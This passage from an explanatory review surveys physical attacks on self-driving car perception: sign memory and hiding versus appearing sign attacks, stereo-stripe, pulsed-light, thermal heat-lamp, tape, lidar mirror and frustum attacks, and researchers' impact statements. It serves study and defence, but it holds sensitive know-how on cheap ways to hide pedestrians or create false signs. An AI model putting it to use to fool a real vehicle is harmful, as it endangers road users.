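The researchers then investigated why so many attacks failed and found that some cars keep signs in memory. They parked each car, showed it an unaltered roadside sign for one or three seconds, and then hid the sign. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove past the spot. In every run, C2, C3 and C4 behaved as if the sign were still there. They displayed a stored speed limit as they passed the spot, and C2 cleared a stored stop sign after passing it. C1 did not retain the sign in any run.

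When the detector loses an object, an ordinary tracker keeps it for about three seconds at most. These cars seem to store a sign's type and position until they have driven past it, however long that takes. Wang, Xie and colleagues call this spatial memorization. The design makes sense for speed limits, which apply only from the sign onwards. By the time the car should display the new limit, the sign is beside it and probably out of the camera's view.

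Sign memory makes hiding attacks harder and appearing attacks easier. To hide a real sign, a pattern has to work at every moment when the car might otherwise detect and store it. To create a false sign, the pattern has to work only once. Suppose that a car has n separate chances to detect a sign on its approach, and that a pattern fools the model with probability p each time, independently. Then

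chance that hiding succeeds = pⁿ

chance that appearing succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With ten chances, the results are very different for the two kinds of attack:

| Success at each moment (p) | Hiding succeeds for the whole approach | Appearing succeeds at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost 0% | 65% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 35% | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 90% | Almost 100% |

Assuming independence exaggerates the difference, because a pattern's successes in neighbouring frames tend to be correlated. If all ten moments gave the same result, both kinds of attack would succeed with probability p, as if there were no memory. Real approaches to a sign should fall between these extremes.

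A carmaker could make false signs harder to create by requiring several detections before the car stores a sign, but this would make real signs easier to hide. If the car had ten independent chances to detect a sign and required three detections instead of one, a pattern that creates a false detection 10% of the time would succeed in 7% of cases instead of 65%. A pattern that prevents detection of a real sign 90% of the time would succeed in 93% of cases instead of 35%. The better setting depends on which error is more dangerous, and that may differ between a stop sign and a speed limit sign.

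Memory cannot fully explain why the attacks failed. All six attacks on C1 failed even though it showed no lasting memory, and the only car that any attack fooled was C2, which remembers signs. The models themselves probably differ a good deal in how easily these patterns fool them, though C1 may still track signs for a few seconds, and four cars are too few to separate the causes.

### New scores for old attacks

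Wang, Xie and colleagues turned the idea of sign memory into a score that other researchers can calculate without a car. Let d be the distance from which a model normally detects the sign, v the car's speed and t the shortest time in which the car can store a sign. The car travels v · t metres in that time, so it has n = d / (v · t) chances on its approach. The researchers divide the approach into k stretches and measure the attack's per-frame success rate in each, f₁ to f_k. Their scores for hiding and appearing attacks are

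SysHA = (f₁ · f₂ · … · f_k)^(n/k)

SysAA = 1 − ((1 − f₁) · (1 − f₂) · … · (1 − f_k))^(n/k)

If the success rate is the same in every stretch, these formulas reduce to the simpler ones above. Because the hiding score multiplies the rates, one stretch where the attack usually fails can make the score low even if the attack does well in the others. For example, RP2 hid a stop sign from its own surrogate in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres.

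The team printed the three hiding attacks, measured them outdoors over 30 metres, and averaged the scores over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and storage times of 0.05 to 1 second. The transfer columns show averages over six other research models.

| Attack | Own surrogate, average over frames | Own surrogate, with memory | Transfer, average over frames | Transfer, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
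| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

With memory included, the RP2 and FTE attacks did better on unfamiliar models than on their own surrogates. This is probably because some of the six models missed the sign at nearly every distance, which raised the average.

Appearing attacks score higher when the scoring includes memory. The SIB paper's appearing attack seemed weaker than its hiding attack when judged frame by frame, but with memory included it scored 87.6% on its own surrogate and 64.2% in transfer, against 45.1% and 12.4% for hiding. The paper also introduced a nested pattern, with an inner part for short range and an outer part for long range. When Wang, Xie and colleagues added this pattern to an RP2 appearing attack, the average rate over frames rose from under 70% to over 80%, but the score with memory rose only from 98.2% to 100%.

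These scores depend heavily on how long the car needs to store a sign, and the experiments show only that this takes at most one second. At 30 mph, RP2's per-frame rates on its own surrogate give a hiding score of about 15% if storage takes a full second and about 2% if it takes half a second. The revised rates show how much memory can matter, but they do not reliably predict how any particular car would perform.

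The formula also suggests that the rooftop test was unusually hard for hiding attacks. A car takes about 13 seconds to cover 30 metres at 5 mph, and a little over 2 seconds at 30 mph. If the car needs one second to store a sign, a pattern that works 90% of the time would hide the sign for the whole approach 24% of the time at 5 mph and 79% of the time at 30 mph. Blur and vibration at higher speeds might weaken the pattern, or make the sign harder to detect even without it. Repeating the test on a closed track at normal road speeds would show which effect is larger.

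### Research classifiers that are easy to fool

The contrast with earlier papers may come partly from the models they attacked. Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, point out that even new attacks usually target the same few networks. Two of these, LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, date from the original sticker experiments by Eykholt and colleagues. Each is named after its usual training set, which consists of photographs of American signs for LISA-CNN and German signs for GTSRB-CNN.

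The team trained each network on both sets of photographs to separate the effect of the network from the effect of the photographs. They then computed one pattern that resembled dirt or graffiti and another that could be conspicuous. They printed the altered stop signs, pinned them to a wall and moved a camera towards them. The table shows how often the network gave the wrong answer the attacker had chosen.

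| Network | American signs, subtle pattern | American signs, visible pattern | German signs, subtle pattern | German signs, visible pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% | 1.7% | 39.1% |
| GTSRB-CNN | 52.0% | 61.0% | 2.7% | 4.6% |
| CNN with a step that straightens the image | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

When trained on American signs, LISA-CNN closely resembles the classifier that the original stickers fooled in every stationary test. The same small network was far harder to fool with a subtle pattern when trained on the German photographs. Pavlitska and colleagues attribute this to the size of the datasets. The American set had 6,834 images in 16 classes, and the German set had 51,839 images in 43 classes.

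They also attacked five general-purpose image networks, but only with image files. These networks were usually much less vulnerable than the standard sign classifiers, though often slightly less accurate on clean signs. The wall test covered few signs and did not include the general-purpose networks, so it cannot rank the models precisely. Still, an attack that works on LISA-CNN alone provides little evidence about production cars.

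But production software is not always harder to fool than research models. In its original paper, RP2 transferred to research models only 18.9% of the time, yet one version defeated C2's stop sign function on all three runs. Wang, Xie and colleagues suggest that carmakers may be slow to adopt newer models, or may tune their software to avoid false alarms. Software tuned that way would report a stop sign only on strong evidence, which would make the sign easier to hide.

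### Posters that cars read as signs

The strongest recent results on production cars come from an appearing attack, as expected from sign memory. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DiffSign, which uses a diffusion model to generate a poster that resembles a logo or street art, while adjusting the image so that a surrogate detector detects a chosen sign. Most earlier attacks adjusted individual pixels, which often produced odd-looking noise that was overfitted to one surrogate.

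The team drove two production cars from leading brands past the posters ten times in each scenario, with the poster in front of the car or off to the side, while a passenger watched the displays. One attack was meant to produce a 5 km/h speed limit and the other a "Children Crossing" warning. The researchers cleared each car's memory between runs so that one success could not carry over into the next. The attacks succeeded in 97% of all runs.

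The posters were less consistent on research models. The stop sign poster fooled the surrogate model in 85.4% of frames on sunny days but 47.8% at night. Ma and colleagues argue that sign memory would still raise system-level success to 100% at night. This inference is reasonable for a car that stores a sign after one short detection, but they did not test the stop sign poster on a production car.

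In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought that a DiffSign image contained a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine one. Only 41% thought the image was likely to appear in daily life, so many people might find a poster of it strange. An attacker who does not mind being noticed could put up a copy of a genuine speed limit sign, which should work on any car that reads signs. Passers-by are less likely to recognise a DiffSign poster as a false sign and report it than they are a copy.

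Other researchers are still working on altering real signs. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, put the pattern around the edge of the sign, because drivers look mainly at the number or symbol in the middle. They report success rates of up to 90% on research networks and also tested printed signs from different distances and angles. But these networks classify a picture of a sign, while a car must first find the sign in the scene. Wang, Xie and colleagues also leave open whether a car keeps its first reading of a sign or replaces it with later ones. An attack that changes one speed limit into another has to work from far away if the first reading stays, and at close range if later readings replace it.

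### From the display to the controls

Of these tests on production cars, only the two on Teslas in 2019 and 2020 made a car steer or accelerate differently because of an altered road or sign. Jia and colleagues, Wang, Xie and colleagues, and Ma and colleagues all judged success by what the car displayed. A wrong display is most dangerous if the driver relies on it, or if the car adjusts its speed to the limit it reads.

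Ma and colleagues tested the effect on driving only in simulation. Their false stop sign made a simulated car stop in all ten runs, while three versions of earlier attacks never did. The detector recognised the SIB poster only at short range, too late to affect the car's decision. A production car might behave differently, because its software can check whether a reading is plausible. A sudden 5 km/h limit on a motorway, or an 85 mph limit on a road where the map lists 35, should not change the car's speed without other evidence.

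None of these teams tested a driverless taxi, which may also use a detailed map. The rooftop signs in the test by Wang, Xie and colleagues were not on any map, so map data cannot explain why the attacks failed there. On a public street, a map could make up for a hidden stop sign. It would help less at roadworks, where a temporary sign may be only a few hours old and the car has to rely on its cameras.

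## Attacks on cameras, depth and lidar, and their effect on driving

When an attacker alters a road sign, the car's camera records the sign accurately, but a model misreads it. Other attacks corrupt the sensor's data as it forms an image or measures a distance. Every model that uses the sensor then receives the same wrong data, so the attacker often doesn't need a surrogate model or gradients. These attacks avoid the transfer problem that probably stopped many sign attacks from working on production cars, but they face new limits on distance, lighting and position.

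| Attack | Equipment | Distance and speed tested | What the attacker needs | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating pattern against stereo cameras | Projector | Half a second in a driving test; up to 40 km/h in simulation | A pattern in the cameras' view | Two commercial cameras, a test vehicle and a simulator |
| Pulsed light against cameras that merge exposures | 2-watt lamp | 2 m indoors; 3 m from a parked car | A clear line to the lens | Seven separate cameras and one driver-assistance device |
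| Heat against thermal cameras | $20 ceramic lamp | 0.5 to 50 m; up to 40 km/h | A lamp in the camera's view and some knowledge of the camera | Three cameras, mounted on a small research vehicle and a car |
| Tape | Tape | On the sensor itself | Physical contact with the car | Lidar and camera sensors |
| Mirrors against lidar | Mirrors | Placed in the scene | Mirrors in the lidar's view | Driving software in a simulator |
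| Light signal to an infected lidar | Handheld light source | From outside the vehicle | Malware already in the lidar | Research vehicle with production software |

### Stripes that change a measured distance

A stereo camera has two lenses side by side. Software finds the same point in both images and measures how far it shifts sideways from one to the other. Near objects shift more than distant ones:

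distance = f · B / d

Here f is the focal length in pixels, B is the distance between the lenses and d is the shift in pixels. To find d, the software compares a small piece of the left image with many positions along the same row of the right image and picks the closest match.

A number plate usually has one clear best match. Evenly spaced stripes have many, because the picture looks almost the same one stripe further along. *DepthVanish* (2025), a paper on hiding objects from stereo cameras, expresses this as

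C(d) ≈ C(d + n · s)

where C is the mismatch at shift d, s is the spacing of the stripes in pixels and n is any whole number.

For a hypothetical camera with f · B = 100, the back of a car 10 metres away shifts by 10 pixels. If the car carries stripes 5 pixels apart, shifts of 5, 10 and 15 pixels all match about equally well, which correspond to distances of 20, 10 and 6.7 metres. A 5-pixel mistake can therefore add 10 metres to the estimated distance or remove only 3.3. As the camera approaches, the shift and the stripe spacing grow in proportion, so a car that seems twice as far away as it is will keep seeming so while the software makes the same wrong match.

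When several positions match almost equally well, small differences determine which one the system selects. Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, trace the weakness to the way stereo cameras divide a scene into pixels and to the calibration process. They could control the measured distance of a real obstacle with simple repeating patterns and no machine learning. On the commercial ZED2 camera, obstacles appeared up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. Neural networks that estimate depth had a similar weakness.

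*DepthVanish* found that simply repeating a pattern did not work. A patch of this kind 7 metres away was estimated to be 7.1 metres away, so the researchers had to optimise the pattern's structure. Both results could be right if the effect depends on how the stripes line up with a particular camera's pixels, or if some models use the patch's edges and surroundings to find the correct match. Either way, a striped object will not fool every stereo system.

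Ordinary objects can also cause the error. The striped pattern of a fence can be enough, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). Manufacturers therefore have a reason to fix the problem even if nobody attacks their cars.

For the driving test, the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. Part of the vehicle then appeared closer than it was, and a half-second attack triggered emergency braking in a popular driving framework. They tested speeds of up to 40 km/h only in CARLA, a driving simulator.

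This is stronger evidence than a missed detection because the error led to a braking command, though not to a collision. Sudden braking is dangerous mainly if another vehicle is following closely. An obstacle that appears too far away could be worse, since the car might brake too late, but the reported driving result covers only obstacles that appear too close.

*DoubleStar* (2021) describes how stereo camera software can also mistake two separate bright lights, or the lens flare they cause, for one object, and so measure the distance to an obstacle that is not there.

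Bhupathiraju and colleagues found existing defences ineffective and propose checking the matching scores instead. If several positions score almost equally well, the software can treat the distance as unreliable, but it then needs another way to measure how far away the striped surface is.

### Pulsed light and merged exposures

A single exposure often can't capture both a dark street and bright headlights. Many cameras therefore take several exposures of different lengths in quick succession and merge them, a method called high dynamic range (HDR). It works well only if the light stays steady across the exposures.

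In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) disrupted this process with a rapidly pulsing lamp. The pulses add more light to some exposures than to others, so the merged picture can come out too bright, too dark or low in contrast. On a Wyze security camera, the pulses made the typical picture slightly darker than it was with no lamp, although steady light and random flashes both made it brighter.

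Results varied widely between cameras. The pulses made half of the frames from an iPhone 16 Pro, and a third of those from the Wyze, at least 80% darker than steady light of the same measured strength did. Several other cameras mostly produced brighter pictures. HDR, which merges exposures, can't explain the whole effect, because 27% of frames from one camera without it also lost at least half their brightness.

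The driving experiment used a comma 3X, an aftermarket device that runs the driver-assistance software OpenPilot. The car was parked, with the lamp 3 metres in front of the camera. In 23% of frames, the area around a traffic cone was at least 50% darker than without the pulses. The areas around a pedestrian and a speed limit sign became brighter instead, with glare nearby.

OpenPilot normally displayed a green path, or a red one when an object blocked the way. It displayed neither under the pulses. Domeke and colleagues could not see the software's internal state, and they do not claim that object detection, planning or control failed.

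The attack also has a short range. In a simulation with a stronger 12-watt lamp, the effect fell sharply beyond about 10 metres, and in daylight it stayed below about 8% even at the closest settings. A car at 30 miles an hour covers 10 metres in three-quarters of a second. A lamp on the vehicle in front could work for longer, but only if the two vehicles stayed close together.

Domeke and colleagues propose discarding any exposure whose brightness does not fit. In simulated night scenes, their filter caught all 756 corrupted exposures and reduced the typical brightness error from 60% to 13%. But the test corrupted only the longest of three exposures, so it provides little evidence of how the filter would handle an attack that affects two at once. The unoptimised code also took about 109 milliseconds per picture, while a camera running at 20 frames a second delivers a picture every 50 milliseconds.

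### Heat that hides a pedestrian

Thermal cameras measure heat radiation and can detect people in darkness or fog. *The Heat is On* (Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lists Zoox, Nuro and Waymo Via among the companies that have built them into automated vehicles. The researchers found three weaknesses and could exploit all of them with a ceramic lamp sold for keeping reptiles warm.

One weakness is in how the camera adjusts contrast. In some scenes, its software simply stretches the range between the coldest and hottest points to fill the available shades of grey:

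shade = 255 · (I − I_min) / (I_max − I_min)

I is the reading at one pixel, and the other two values are the lowest and highest in the picture. (The researchers add a constant scaling factor.) This example assumes, as a simplification, that readings follow temperature exactly. In a scene that runs from 20°C to 40°C, a pedestrian at 32°C is 153 shades brighter than the coldest background. Adding a lamp at 240°C shrinks the difference to 14 shades, so the pedestrian almost disappears from the picture.

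The researchers mounted three thermal cameras on a car and drove it at 40 km/h from 50 metres away towards a pedestrian standing beside the lamp. They then ran three object detectors on the recorded images. All three detectors missed the pedestrian every time in images from one camera, a FLIR Boson. They missed the pedestrian 93% to 100% of the time with the second camera and 43% to 78% of the time with the third.

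The Boson result depends partly on the camera's contrast setting. In the outdoor tests, the team adjusted this setting to stretch the picture in the vulnerable way, imitating a scene with widely varying temperatures. Such scenes are fairly common. In a public set of thermal driving images, 19% met the condition at one typical setting and 32% at a higher one.

The calibration weakness can create a false obstacle. Every few minutes, the camera measures how far each pixel has drifted and corrects for it. If a hot object is in view at that moment, the correction is wrong for those pixels, and a mark in the shape of the object stays in the picture after the object is gone. When the hot object was a lamp masked to look like a person, detectors reported a pedestrian in at least 55% to 92% of images at 40 km/h, depending on the camera.

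A hot object can also reflect inside the lens and appear a second time on the opposite side of the picture. This worked only at very close range, and the team's moving tests went no faster than 2.5 km/h.

None of these tests connected the detectors to a vehicle's brakes. A planner might also be able to reject the calibration mark, because a real pedestrian grows in the picture as the car approaches, while the mark keeps the same size and position until the next calibration. For the contrast weakness, the researchers propose ignoring very hot regions before stretching the picture, which cut the loss in detection performance from 50% to 4%.

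### Tape and other cheap methods

In August 2026, researchers from Munich presented what they call perspective-shift attacks at the VehicleSec conference. The attacker has to put a specific kind of tape over the lidar or camera, as Laskov (2026) explains in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*. This requires touching the car, but both sensors are accessible from outside, and few drivers inspect them.

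Software can easily detect a completely covered sensor because it returns no useful data. Tape that lets through a plausible but distorted view would be harder to notice. A fleet operator can check each vehicle's sensors against a known scene whenever it returns to its depot, but a private owner usually has no equivalent routine.

Attacks in this field are often cheap. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (Zimmer, 2025) reports one that costs less than $50 and takes a few tens of seconds to deploy. It also presents a detector with an F1-score, which reflects both missed attacks and false alarms, of up to 99%. Defences against cheap attacks can therefore be effective if manufacturers install them.

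### False and missing lidar points

A lidar converts the delay t of each echo into a distance:

distance = c · t / 2

where c is the speed of light. An attacker who fires a laser at the sensor can imitate an echo. If the false echo arrives 100 nanoseconds after the real one would have, the point appears 15 metres too far away. A convincing obstacle needs many such points, so the attacker has to aim at a moving sensor and time the pulses very precisely. A lidar that varies the timing of its own pulses makes this harder.

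Hiding a real obstacle from a driving system is potentially more dangerous than making it detect a false one. *You Can't See Me* (Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2023) presents physical attacks that hide real obstacles from lidar-based driving frameworks.

Mirrors can add false points or hide real objects without a laser or any timing. If a mirror 10 metres ahead deflects a pulse towards a wall 8 metres to the side, the echo returns along the same path and the lidar records a point 18 metres straight ahead. If the mirror deflects the pulse into open sky, no echo returns, and the object behind the mirror is missing from the data. *Seeing is Deceiving* (Yahia, Alla and colleagues, 2025) used mirrors in both ways and, in simulation, produced hazardous behaviour in Autoware, an open-source driving system.

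*Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) assumes an attacker with far more access, who has already planted malware in the lidar's firmware or drivers and later activates it with a light signal from a handheld device. The target was an autonomous vehicle that ran an unmodified production driving system and had its other sensors working normally. Because the light only triggers the malware, the main defence is to protect the lidar's supply chain and software updates.

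### What a second sensor can correct

Combining sensors protects a car only if the software resolves disagreements in the right way. Consider two simple rules for a car with a camera and a lidar, when an attacker fools only the camera:

| Rule | Camera misses a real obstacle | Camera reports a false obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Brake if either sensor reports an obstacle | The car brakes | The car brakes for nothing |
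| Brake only if both sensors agree | The car does not brake | The car ignores it |

Neither rule stops both attacks. Real systems weigh the evidence in more complicated ways, but the same trade-off applies. A more cautious rule prevents more collisions with real obstacles but also makes it easier to stop the car with a fake one.

*Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) found that earlier lidar spoofing attacks could not disrupt software that combined lidar with a camera, because the false points appeared where the camera recorded no object.

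An attacker can avoid this conflict with a frustum attack. A camera measures direction well but distance poorly, so a car it detects could be anywhere inside a widening region that extends from the lens, known as a frustum. False lidar points inside that region agree with the camera's picture even if their distance is wrong. According to Duke University's *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles*, this attack worked on six perception designs, three of which combined a camera with lidar, and evaded three specialised defences.

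*What Would Trojans Do?* (2023) found that attacks on the camera alone had limited effect on vehicles with several sensors, and it treats lidar as the critical component to protect. Its proposed defences include a monitor that looks for disagreement between sensors, which would help against a crude false obstacle but would have less disagreement to detect in a frustum attack.

Combining thermal and ordinary cameras only partly defended against heat. *The Heat is On* added the effects of the lamp to thermal images and left the matching ordinary photographs unchanged. The average precision of pedestrian detection, a score from 0 to 1, had been at least 0.94. It fell by 0.31 in one combined model and by 0.80 in the other. Lens reflections made the two models detect false pedestrians in up to 98% and 91% of images. Because ordinary cameras perform badly at night, one of the models tends to favour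 the thermal image, which probably made the attack easier.

Domeke and colleagues point out that traffic lights, like signs, may have no backup in radar or lidar. Software may also keep relying on a damaged camera image that arrives on time and in the correct format.

### From a perception error to a collision

Relatively few studies test how an attack affects the car's behaviour. *Partial-Information, Longitudinal Cyber Attacks on Sensing in Autonomy* (2023) observed that most earlier work examined single frames or short stretches of perception and few researchers had demonstrated measurable safety incidents. Its own tests covered longer periods and included simulations with Apollo, driving software from the Chinese company Baidu.

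In the stop-sign simulation by Wang, Luo and colleagues, the car had a braking distance of about 15 metres at 30 miles an hour. A pulsing roadside lamp that works within about 10 metres would take effect after such a car had started to brake for a visible obstacle. The heat lamp still halved the brightness of a pedestrian in the thermal image at 20 metres, so it could prevent the first detection as well as later ones. This makes heat the more serious threat for a car that depends on thermal images, although a working lidar could still detect the pedestrian.

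Tracking filters out brief errors, but longer ones can get through. The half-second stereo attack would last for 10 frames at 20 frames a second, long enough to pass a rule that requires a few consecutive detections. A rule that required a full second of evidence would block it, but the car would then travel 11 metres at 40 km/h, or 28 metres at 100 km/h, before it reacted to a real obstacle.

Attackers can try to stay just above such a limit. Kaspersky's *Tesla and Mobileye autopilots duped by “phantoms”* describes experiments in which researchers briefly projected images onto the road and nearby objects, or inserted them into a roadside advertisement for a fraction of a second. Tesla and Mobileye driver-assistance systems both reacted. The attacker mainly needed to know how long the image had to last. Unlike a sticker, a projected image leaves nothing at the scene for an investigator to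 photograph once the projector is off.

An error in estimated distance can make a car brake at the wrong time. Suppose a car travelling at 40 km/h plans to brake gently, at 3 metres per second squared, which requires about 20.6 metres to stop. If the obstacle seems twice as far away as it is, the car starts braking with only 10.3 metres left. If another sensor reveals the true distance at that moment, the car can still stop, but it has to brake twice as hard. If the error lasts longer, the car may not have enough room to stop.

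Camera attacks can also slow the software down or make the car misjudge its own position, according to *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks on automated vehicles. At 50 km/h, a delay of 200 milliseconds adds 2.8 metres to the stopping distance. An error in position makes a map less effective as a safeguard, because the car may look up the wrong lane or junction. Maps don't protect against false or hidden pedestrians, because they contain only fixed features.

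The planner can then respond to uncertain information by slowing down early, leaving a larger gap or prompting a human driver to take over. In many cases, slowing down causes a delay where there might have been a collision, but it also gives an attacker a reliable way to stop traffic.

### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis often have different sensors from cars with driver assistance. Tesla relies on cameras alone, while Waymo and most other manufacturers combine several types of sensor (Weißenberg 2026, *Kamera gegen Sensorfusion*). Weißenberg adds that both approaches have trouble recognising unusual situations.

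None of the experiments above used a driverless taxi in passenger service. They tested some of the kinds of parts these taxis use, such as lidar and thermal cameras, and ran driving software such as Apollo and Autoware in simulation. A company's vehicle may have overlapping sensors, private maps, remote staff and monitoring that these tests left out. The activists who put cones on robotaxis showed how the cars respond to a real object on the bonnet, but not whether false sensor data would have the same effect.

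A convincing test would put a complete vehicle on a closed track, attack one sensor while the others kept working, and record braking, steering and the distance to the obstacle. It would need separate trials for real obstacles that the attack hides and false ones that it creates, because a vehicle designed to stop whenever its sensors disagree might avoid every hidden pedestrian but also brake sharply when nothing is there.

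## What attack researchers say about misuse of their work

Researchers who publish attacks often discuss the risk of misuse in the same paper. These discussions became easier to compare in 2020, when NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, began requiring a statement of each paper's broader impact, including possible harm.

### A faster attack in 2020

Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, described a way to attack a black-box model with fewer queries. Query-based attacks often try random patterns, most of which barely change the target's output. Tashiro and colleagues used a surrogate model to choose better ones:

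pattern = gradient of (w · g(x)), scaled to length 1

Here g(x) is the surrogate's list of scores for the image x, one for each class, and w is an equally long list of random weights. Each new w gives a pattern that strongly changes the surrogate's scores in a different way and usually affects the target too. With four surrogates, the average number of queries an existing score-based attack needed on everyday photographs fell from 909 to 242 for causing any error, and from 7,114 to 3,503 for causing a chosen error. A decision-based attack needed fewer than 3,500 queries to find alterations as small as those rival methods found with 10,000.

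In their impact statement, the researchers write that their work "makes adversarial attacks more practical and strong" and that malicious users could do harm with it. They name driving and face recognition systems as possible targets, although they tested neither. They argue that nobody can develop robust models without strong attacks, and say that in recent years new attacks had broken earlier defences and better defences had followed.

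The paper also contains a white-box version of the attack, which lowered a defended model's accuracy about as far as the best earlier attack did, using less than a fiftieth of the computation. Developers can use this version to test their own models. The black-box version's query savings mainly help someone who doesn't have the model's parameters, but Tashiro and colleagues give the same justification for both versions.

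### Later statements

*ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) further reduced the number of queries needed by attacks that see only the model's final answer. RayS, the most efficient attack in tests by Debenedetti and colleagues, uses about ten queries to measure how strong a change in a given direction must be before the model makes an error. ADBA instead tests two directions at the same strength. If only one fools the model, that direction is better. If each direction independently has a 50% chance of working, exactly one works half the time (2 × ½ × ½), so the comparison takes two rounds on average, or four queries. The best version of ADBA more than halved the median number of queries on all six research models tested.

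The researchers contradict themselves about the consequences of their work. At the end of their experiments, they write that the method does not target any real system and that there is "no potential negative impact". In an appendix, they concede that such attacks could create security risks in real applications, then argue that attacks help developers find and fix weaknesses, for example in automated cars. The first claim is reasonable for the experiments themselves, but it doesn't cover what readers might do with the code, which the team put online.

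*Frame the adversary* (Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that transfers unusually well between research models. On everyday photographs, it fooled unseen models without special defences 74.5% of the time on average, against 33.6% for AutoAttack, a standard attack. The comparison is approximate because the two methods limit the size of the change to an image differently. The researchers accept that somebody could misuse the work against vision systems, but believe that the benefits of studying these weaknesses openly outweigh the risks. They add that the work introduces no fundamentally new attack capability. The type of attack may not be new, but an attacker would probably care more that the success rate had doubled. The researchers suggest that developers could train models to resist the attack, but leave this for future work.

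Some other recent papers include a defence that the researchers had already tested. In 2025, Kim and colleagues presented a face model that resisted their attack. In 2026, Domeke and colleagues presented a filter against pulsed light, and *The Heat is On* presented a correction for very hot regions in thermal images. Vendors can try these defences immediately.

### Four reasons for publishing

The statements from 2020, 2024 and 2026 all rely mainly on the argument that attacks lead to better defences.

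Researchers could also argue that attackers would find the same weakness anyway. None of the three statements includes this argument explicitly, though Kouni and colleagues come close when they describe their attack as nothing fundamentally new. The argument is awkward in an attack paper because researchers usually spend the rest of the paper showing that their method works better than any earlier one.

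Another reason is that people at risk deserve a warning. Kim and colleagues gave one to dating apps and their users by pointing out that romance scammers could use the attack. A general method tested on research models gives the public much less to act on, and even a product test may not help buyers if the researchers withhold the product's name, as Yang and colleagues did.

The fourth possible reason is that deployed systems have other safeguards, so a published attack does little damage. Tesla argued along these lines when it replied to Tencent's researchers about false lane markings. Attack researchers have less incentive to make this argument, since it would also make their own results seem less important, and none of the three impact statements includes it.

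### Impact statements in 91 papers

Kendra Albert, who was also lead author on *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, and three colleagues surveyed such statements more widely in *Adversarial for Good?* (2021). They wanted to know why so few specialists in adversarial attacks build tools that help people resist harmful systems.

Four researchers searched the titles of all 1,918 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2020 for words such as "attack", "robust" and "poison", which gave 154 papers. They checked these by hand and kept 91 about attacks on machine learning models or defences against them. Of these, 88 had an impact statement. The researchers developed their categories by reading the 16 papers the conference had selected as spotlights. All four classified each spotlight paper, two of them classified each of the others, and they settled disagreements by discussion.

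| What the statement did | Papers out of 88 |
|---|---|
| Mainly restated conclusions or future work | 58 |
| Named no negative impact | 43 |
| Named a security harm | 23 |
| Named another kind of harm to society | 13 |
| Discussed the ethics of doing the research | 5 |
| Treated robustness as good in itself | 62 |
| Treated attackers as bad and defenders as good | 38 |

The most common security concern was that adversaries would use published attacks, which Tashiro and colleagues also raised. Another 43 papers named no negative impact, but the published counts don't show how many of these were attack papers. The sample also includes papers on defences, whose authors have less reason to worry about helping an attacker.

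Sixty-two papers treated robustness as good in itself, 11 clearly did not, and the researchers could not classify the other 15. This count is good evidence that few authors raised the possibility that evasion can be legitimate, but weaker evidence that they would reject it. When authors mentioned a specific application, it was mostly automated driving or healthcare, where almost everyone wants robust systems. Someone who praises robustness with a car in mind may not want to make a surveillance camera harder to evade.

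Albert and colleagues also found that military funders supported 32 of the 91 papers, and that authors generally did not discuss how their funding might affect the impact of their work. Albert and colleagues caution that military funding does not directly turn a paper into a weapon, but they think it can influence what a field considers important.

### What an impact statement can reveal

Albert and colleagues make their conclusion about the field's values conditional on the statements reflecting those values accurately. There are good reasons to doubt that they do. The conference required the statements, and authors knew that reviewers might read them, so they had an incentive to mention enough risk to seem responsible but not enough to cast doubt on the paper. Two-thirds of the statements mainly restated conclusions or future work, which suggests that many authors treated the task as a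 formality.

Researchers may have thought carefully about misuse even if their statement on it is short. They may have argued for months about whether to publish, or warned a manufacturer without mentioning it. The statements also can't show how often researchers hold work back, because a team that decided its attack was too dangerous to publish would not appear in the sample.

Researchers' statements about misuse show which arguments they expect their colleagues to accept. Readers can judge how a team handled the risk only from what it did, such as when it told the vendor, whether it released its code and whether it tested a defence.

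### From a free statement to a checklist

NeurIPS required the stand-alone statement for only one year. NeurIPS (2021) replaced it with a checklist and let authors decide where in the paper to discuss possible harm. The discussion now had to fit within the page limit, which had not applied to the 2020 statements. The organisers extended the limit at the same time, but discussing misuse still left less space for experiments.

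The checklist gives authors more specific prompts than the original instruction to discuss positive and negative outcomes. NeurIPS (2022) told authors that they "should" also discuss ways to reduce any negative effects their work might have. Its examples included gated release (giving a model only to approved users) and publishing a defence together with an attack. By 2026, the wording had weakened to "could". The 2026 guidelines also say that much foundational research has no particular application, but that authors should point out any direct path to a harmful one.

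NeurIPS (2026) still requires the checklist, but not a separate section on impact. The conference goes further in its code of ethics, under which researchers whose work could open security vulnerabilities should recommend or implement protections, and those who expose a flaw in a particular system should follow its owner's disclosure procedure. The conference can reject a paper or revoke its publication for violations.

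On this checklist, Kouni and colleagues answered "yes" to the question on broader impacts and referred to their impact statement. A separate question concerns safeguards for releasing models or data with a high risk of misuse, such as image generators, and they answered that their paper posed no such risks. This doesn't necessarily contradict their first answer, because they planned to release code for an attack, which the safeguards question doesn't clearly cover.

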